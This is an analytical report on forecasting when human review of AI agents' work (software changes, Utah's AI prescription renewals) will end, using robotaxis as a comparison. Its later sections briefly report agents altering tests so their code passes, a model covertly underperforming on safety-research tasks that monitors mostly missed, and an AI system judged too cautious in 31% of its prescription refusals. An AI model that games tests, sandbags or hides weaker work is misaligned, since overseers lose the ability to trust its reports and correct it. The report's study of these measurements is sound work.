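The first and last thresholds are a factor of 1,000 apart, or ten doublings of reliability. At 1.5 doublings a year, an agent would take almost seven years to get from one to the other. So a company will probably stop reviewing one type of change after another, and its share of unreviewed changes will rise gradually.

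In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents need three to five nines of reliability to work alone where the stakes are high, and doubt that agents are on course to reach it. If a review costs $30, the cost rule gives the same range for faults that cost between $30,000 and $3 million. That fits the last row of the table, but the rule requires far less reliability for the first two.

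### How much people supervise agents now

Agents already take many actions that nobody approves individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

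The longest 0.1% of turns, meaning stretches of work before the agent stops, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users making more use of what the agent could already do. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

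In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for users on several of its plans so that they no longer had to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a separate automated check, called a classifier, blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. Users had been approving 97% of requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

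The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic has a product to sell. But the experiment suggests that a company can reasonably remove a supervisor who catches very little, even if the agent has not improved. If code reviewers caught only 13.6% of faults, the 1.5% threshold in the example would allow a total fault rate of 11%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

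### More code than people can review

Human review of finished code is also shrinking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. They roughly doubled it in ten months. The total number of changes more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

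| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By April 2026, about a third of changes went in without human review, and people approved about half without a comment. The share that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues call this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the reversal rate doesn't measure outages or how hard code is to maintain.

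Rare faults could still cancel the savings. The company averaged about 7,000 changes a month during the study. At $30 per review, skipping review on 32% of them would save about $67,000 a month, and one $200,000 fault every three months would cost about as much.

It is also unclear whether the company judged the agents reliable enough or had too few reviewers. Late in the study, it deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. But the load on each reviewer had doubled, and most of the increase was in approvals without comment. Code review can decline gradually without anyone deciding to end it, unlike supervision by a safety driver, who is either in the car or not.

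*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, some of which may not use AI, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects active throughout the period, it fell to 40%. Human comments per thousand lines of code roughly halved, even on changes that people reviewed.

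Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether reviewers still understand the code by having independent examiners ask engineers to explain randomly chosen pieces of work without AI help. If engineers would fail to explain one in four pieces, testing them on 17 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No AI company has tried these audits yet.

Companies have a strong incentive to cut the human part of the work, because it seems to limit how much more software they can release with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate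 the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so extra AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort.

A standard production formula shows how tight this limit is. Let *A* be AI effort and *H* human effort, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives output of

*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Raising *A* by 180% while *H* stays the same increases output by 24%, close to the 30% in the data. Even unlimited AI effort would increase output by only 26%. Better agents therefore add little until companies reduce the human work that each release requires, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing it and deciding whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of apps, so faster releases may not bring more users.

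### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Outside software, Utah has set explicit rules for removing human review in stages. Since January 2026, the AI company Doctronic has offered residents prescription renewals for about 190 common medicines. Its system cannot start a new medicine or renew a controlled one. State officials waived legal requirements that blocked the service, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

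Healthesystems summarises the three phases:

1. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards.
3. Physicians review a sample of 5–10% each month.

Medical Economics (2026) reports that the first 250 reviews apply to each class of medicine separately, which would make the trial much longer. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a fault would show a fault rate of at most 1.2%, and all 1,250 would show at most 0.24%. So even a perfect record would not demonstrate 99.9% reliability before physicians moved to sampling.

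After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the company's results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Counting either physician's approval as agreement can raise the figure but not lower it. Physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals too cautious.

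These figures measure agreement between the system and physicians, not harm to patients. After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension, warning that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

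The trial has moved slowly partly because few people use it. It received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If the first two phases apply to each group of medicines, completing both phases for two groups would take 2,500 requests, more than the trial received in nine months. The agreement lasts only 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

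Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that other companies and two health systems have nonetheless joined Utah's programme. This shows interest in the technology, but it is weak evidence that the technology is close to running without physicians.

### Signals to watch

Paid robotaxi rides without a supervisor were a better signal than announcements. The closest equivalent for agents is the share of their work that nobody reviews.

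| Signal | Evidence so far | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work nobody reviews | 32% of changes at the company He and colleagues studied | Reviewers may be overloaded |
| Reviewers per agent | Changes per reviewer doubled at the same company | Reviewers may approve without reading |
| Price per completed task | Doctronic charges $4 per renewal | The fee may cover other costs |
| Supplier accepts liability | Doctronic's users keep their right to sue | A regulator may have required it |
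| Insurance terms | None in the cases above | Insurers may have too few claims to set a price |

A supplier that charges only for completed tasks has to cover the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs it $5 and one in five fails, it must charge at least $6.25 per completed task to break even. A low price is therefore some evidence of a low failure rate, but only for failures that the customer notices before paying. Doctronic's fee is a weak example, because Medical Economics reports that the fee covers identity checks and retrieving medical records.

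A supplier's promise to pay for faults that customers find later would also be a strong signal, for the same reason as a carmaker's acceptance of liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its system and preserves patients' legal remedies. These terms protect patients, but they are a weaker signal because the state set them. An insurer charging the same premium for reviewed and unreviewed work would be stronger evidence than either.

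### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

Once agents are reliable enough, they could spread faster than robotaxis, because running another copy of a program takes computing power but no new factory or depot. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months, compared with about 12 months for Waymo's fleet, but Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

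If each task keeps using more computing power, the number of tasks will grow more slowly than capacity. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending came from engineers who were just starting to use the tool.

A supplier can also change one setting and alter how much many customers supervise their agents, as Anthropic did in August. Supervision could therefore change suddenly, even though each customer has its own threshold.

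Many software faults are also easier to undo than a car crash. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible. If a company can detect a fault quickly and restore the previous version, the fault does less harm and the company can stop reviewing agents' work sooner. Restoring the previous version doesn't undo a data leak or a payment to the wrong account.

Copies of a model can fail together, as robotaxis running the same software can, and an AI reviewer built on the same model as an agent may miss the same faults the agent does. Suppose 1% of the agent's changes are faulty. If the reviewer misses 10% of every kind of fault, 0.1% of changes will be faulty after review. If half of the faults are of a kind the reviewer always misses, and it misses 10% of the rest, 0.55% of changes will be faulty after review.

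Agents can also fail in ways that look like success. An agent that alters a test so that its code passes has defeated the check meant to replace the human reviewer. Gray Swan, a security company, published cheating rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates in ordinary work may be very different. But if every instance of cheating caused a fault, even a 0.8% rate would be more than half of the 1.5% allowance and about 50 times the 0.015% allowance.

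An agent's success rate can also depend on the stated purpose of the work, whereas a car's braking does not depend on why the passenger is travelling. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as research into AI capabilities. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An agent's good average over many tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on one kind of task, even if the tasks look equally difficult.

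Developers may also hold back more reliable models for other reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a pause delays customers in crossing any reliability threshold that requires a better model, much as a suspension delays a robotaxi fleet's growth.

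### A forecast for code review

This forecast, made in early December 2026, is for a mid-sized software company whose agents already write most of its code changes. It gives the chance that the company will release at least half of its changes of a given type without any person reviewing them first. It makes four assumptions:

- After automated tests and AI review, 3% of changes contain a fault that a human reviewer would catch. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 1% and 9%. This is a guess, because companies do not normally publish the rate.
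- That fault rate halves 1.5 times a year, with an 80% chance of between 0.75 and 3 times. The central figure is between the fitted rate for Tesla's supervised system (about one) and the rate that AI benchmarks imply for short tasks (about three).
- After crossing the threshold, the company takes six months to end review if a fault costs $2,000, and a year if it costs $200,000, because the second case requires much more evidence.
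- There is a 20% chance that regulation, customers' contracts, stalled progress or limits on model releases keep human review in place throughout.

The calculation treats the first two quantities as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

| By the end of | A fault costs $2,000 | A fault costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39% | under 1% |
| 2028 | 65% | under 1% |
| 2030 | 78% | 15% |
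| 2032 | 80% | 40% |
| 2035 | 80% | 64% |

The chance reaches 50% in spring 2028 for ordinary changes and around the end of 2033 for high-stakes ones.

The trend at the company He and colleagues studied suggests an earlier date for ordinary changes. The share of all changes made there without human review rose from 11% to 32%. If the odds kept rising at the same rate, the share would reach half between November 2026 and August 2027, depending on whether the rise took about a year or the whole 28 months of the study. But the company had unusually favourable conditions for AI, including no limit on spending. Its unreviewed changes may also have been mostly low-stakes, and some probably went unreviewed because people were too busy. Someone who expects most companies to follow the same path would have reason to raise the 39%.

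The high-stakes forecast depends mainly on how fast agents improve. A company that starts with a 3% fault rate would end review in mid-2030 if the rate halves three times a year, or in mid-2035 if it halves once a year. The starting rate matters less, since starting at 9% instead of 3% would add about a year at the central pace.

A company could estimate its own fault rate, instead of guessing it, by having people carefully review a random sample of changes that have passed its automated checks. At $30 each, 1,000 reviews would cost $30,000. If they found 30 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 2.0% to 4.3%. That would be too high to stop reviewing ordinary changes, but low enough to stop reviewing changes to the wording on an internal page.

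## Checking the record of past forecasts and scoring new ones

Nobody can judge a forecast like the one for code review until its dates arrive. Self-driving cars provide a longer record, because prominent people have been naming dates for them since at least 2012 and most of those dates have passed.

### Dated predictions and what happened

On 25 September 2012, California's governor visited Google to sign a law on testing driverless cars. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, according to *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012).

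In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said he was motivated by making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driver's licence in four and a half years. This was more an aim than a forecast, but MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020* presented it as a plan to make the technology standard on roads within five years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. The latest full review is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The 2019 forecasts in the table, and Elon Musk's from 2015, come from Brooks's post *AGI Has Been Delayed* and readers' comments below it.

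| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | People can "experience this" within five years or so | September 2017 | Missed, unless a ride with a safety driver counts |
| Brin, 2012 | Commercially available within a decade | September 2022 | Met by Waymo's taxis in Chandler; missed if it meant cars people could buy |
| Urmson, 2015 | His son will not get a licence in four and a half years | January 2020 | Missed; Waymo's driverless service opened later that year, in one suburb |
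| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Missed |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open, and very likely right |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | About eight years too late |
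| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas that nobody needs to watch | 2020 | Missed; there were none |
| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis without a safety driver | 31 December 2020 | Right |
| Urmson, 2019 | "Small-scale deployments in the next five years" | 2024 | Met |
| Urmson, 2019 | "Tens of thousands of these vehicles" within five years | 2024 | Missed; Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Seven months late |
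| Musk, January 2026 | Fully autonomous Teslas in "dozens of major cities" | End of 2026 | Eight areas by November |

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none has come true.

The sceptics made their worst mistakes later. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might come soon. But regulators had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo's rapid growth began four months later. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its Cybercab was years from realistic deployment, but Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin eight months later.

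### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and such a prediction is wrong only if the event comes sooner. If 50 cities don't have driverless taxis until 2060, "not before 2028" will still count as correct. A latest date would fix this, and Brooks gave one for a few predictions. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says this prediction is in grave danger of failing.

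He also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he predicted but differ from what companies had promised. He puts Waymo's San Francisco service there because people help the cars remotely. But this help costs too little to stop a fleet from growing, according to the earlier estimate.

Brooks's latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxes this rule for the 50-city prediction and accepts services with remote operators. This is generous, since it makes his prediction easier to disprove. But if he applied the relaxed rule to San Francisco, he would have to record a clear miss. He also declares the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, on the grounds that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. According to Compton, Waymo already had 14 in September, but it would still need to more than triple that number in 2027.

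### What forecasting crowds expected

Forecasting websites ask many people for probabilities and combine them. On Metaculus, one such site, zavaindar (2015) asked *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* The question closed in March 2016. The crowd gave a 35% chance, and the answer was no.

Crowd forecasts look much better on three later questions, where they were 1% for events that didn't happen. *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) had a deadline at the end of 2021, and forecasting closed two months before it. *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (Metaculus, 2022) was about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco in the rush hour, and forecasting closed one day before the deadline. *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020) was about driverless cars in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024, and forecasting closed on the deadline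 itself. If the 1% figures date from near the close, they show only that forecasters could see the events hadn't happened yet.

Crowd forecasts have also predicted dates that were too late. In Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, the median forecast for what appears to be Level 3, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, was October 2022. It was reached in April 2021. Metaculus lists an earlier date, October 2020, for Level 4, which needs no driver within its operating domain, so the levels did not seem to arrive in numerical order.

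### Why the forecasts went wrong

In 2012, Brin cited an encouraging figure: he said Google's cars had driven about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention. That is roughly the distance at which removing the driver became profitable in the earlier worked example. Brin called it "not good enough", and it also left out difficult roads, because the software required a person to take control in construction zones. Fourteen years later, Waymo was still being barred from California's freeways because of construction zones. Brin's forecast was about a product for the public, but his figure came from a supervised demonstration in a limited operating domain.

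S&P Global's *Fuel for thought waiting for autonomy* (2023) partly blames the technology companies that first promoted driverless cars, for treating driving as a sensor and software problem they could solve quickly. That view largely left out permits, depots and remote staff.

Many forecasters also never defined "self-driving". In 2019 Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks accurately quoted the 30 to 50 years as evidence that full autonomy was decades away, and a reader, just as accurately, quoted the five years to argue that Urmson nearly agreed with Musk.

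Extrapolating from a small base caused a different error after 2023. Waymo passed 100,000 rides a week in August 2024, having doubled in about three months. In January 2025, traders in a small prediction market, Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2026?*, put the chance of fewer than a million at only 14%, and their median was between 2 million and 4 million. Waymo's own *2025 year in review* (2025) was more modest, describing the company as on a path to a million by the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026, a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million", according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*.

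The people who know most about a technology often gain from predicting that it will arrive early. Google had lobbied for the law that Brin was celebrating when he made his forecast. Tesla sold customers software on the promise that their cars would one day work as taxis, and Waymo made news with its 2018 minivan agreement. Forecasters often face few consequences for missing a date. In 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's autonomy forecasts, treating them as corporate puffery.

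Sceptics have incentives too. Brooks, for example, scores his own predictions. Sceptics also made the more interesting mistake of treating Musk's record as evidence about Tesla's cars. Musk has promised autonomy within a year or two almost every year since 2013, so another promise shouldn't change a forecast. But the removal of safety monitors in January 2026 was new evidence, and forecasters should have given it weight whatever Musk had said before.

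### Writing a question that can be resolved

Brooks wrote a good test in 2019. To count as a robotaxi, a Tesla had to operate without a human safety driver, take paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and drive on ordinary streets among human drivers. By contrast, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) allowed a safety operator anywhere in the car except the driver's seat and accepted a service limited to pre-selected riders. A "yes" would therefore have been weak evidence that Waymo could run without supervision.

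Even a carefully worded question can need clarification after it opens. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) counted only paid services without backup drivers and specified an official list of metropolitan areas. Five weeks before the deadline, the organisers clarified that the list treated San Jose as separate from San Francisco. The answer was "6 or 7", although Brooks counted five cities on the same date.

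The table turns Brin's "count on one hand" remark into a question about the future: will any one company meet all of these conditions?

| Element | What Brin left open | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Failure measure | How safe the cars must be | At most 7 collisions per 100,000 rides |
| Supervision status | Whether a safety driver may be aboard | No employee in the car or following it; remote assistance allowed |
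| Operating domain | Where and when the cars must work | Public streets in California, day and night |
| Deployment count | How many people must have access | At least 8 million paid rides in the quarter |
| Source | Who decides | The California Public Utilities Commission's quarterly filings |
| Date | Which year | July to September 2028, using filings published by the end of that year |

Eight million rides is about twice Waymo's total for the same quarter of 2026. If its rides keep growing 50% a year, Waymo will give about 9 million in the quarter being forecast, so the answer is uncertain enough to be worth forecasting. The collision limit is near the top of Waymo's recent range. State filings are a safer source than company announcements, because Alphabet, Waymo's parent, gave no weekly ride figure in its last two quarterly calls.

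A "no" could mean too few rides or too many collisions, so it helps to also ask about each separately. The code-review forecast in the previous section can't be resolved either until someone names the company and says who will count its unreviewed changes.

### Scoring a forecast spread over several years

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

*B* = Σ(*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

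Here *fᵢ* is the probability given to outcome *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many people count only the "yes" term, which halves the score. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open's question gave 83% to the right answer and scored about 0.05, compared with 0.80 for equal chances on all five answers. However, most of the year had passed by the time of that forecast. If Waymo ends 2026 below a million rides a week, Manifold's January 2025 forecast will score 0.92, worse than the 0.83 for equal chances on its six answers.

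Suppose four people forecast the year in which a company first meets the conditions above, and it does so in 2029.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never | Brier score | Average yearly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 10% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Equal chances | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Confident in 2028 | 10% | 80% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1.55 | 0.21 |
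| Confident in 2027 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1.55 | 0.36 |

For the first row, the Brier score is 0.10² + 0.25² + (0.30 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.20², or about 0.63.

The ordinary score penalizes a one-year miss and a two-year miss equally. The last column corrects this by scoring, for each year from 2027 to 2030, the forecast probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The spread-out forecast gives 10%, 35%, 65% and 80%, and the true answers are no, no, yes and yes. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, which average 0.07. This method also produces a first result at the end of 2027, so the forecaster can start learning before the event happens.

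One result is weak evidence of skill. If the company had met the conditions in 2027, the most confident forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.05 and the cautious one 1.03. Telling good judgement from luck takes dozens of questions, and they should not all depend on the same company.

### When to update, and what to change

Reviewing a robotaxi forecast once a quarter is enough, because California's filings are quarterly. A major model release is also a reason to review a forecast about AI agents. Between reviews, a forecaster should update only when an event changes one of the inputs.

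| New evidence | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A new safety standard, a large jury award or an insurer's price | The threshold |
| Failure counts and exposure for a new software version | The date of crossing |
| Results from a new operating domain, such as snow | The date for that domain |
| Weekly rides, vehicle deliveries, permits or new depots | The growth rate |
| A fleet-wide suspension | The growth rate, and the threshold if the rules change |
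| An executive's new target date | Nothing, without other evidence |

Forecasters should record each revision as a new entry beside the old one so that they can score both. Brooks does this well. He has not changed the wording or dates of his 2018 predictions, and he has put later comments in a separate column.

Manifold's traders updated in the right direction but too little. By February 2026, they had raised the chance of fewer than a million rides in *How many Waymo rides per week at end of 2026?* from 14% to 26%. Waymo had just reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and FutureSearch puts its growth since the previous April at about 5% a month. That pace would mean about 680,000 weekly rides by the end of the year, so "fewer than a million" should have been the favourite. Waymo's announcement of 500,000 in late March was a reason to raise the growth estimate again, but Alphabet then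 said nothing about weekly rides in July and October, which was a reason to lower it. A company that has publicised each milestone would probably have announced the next one.
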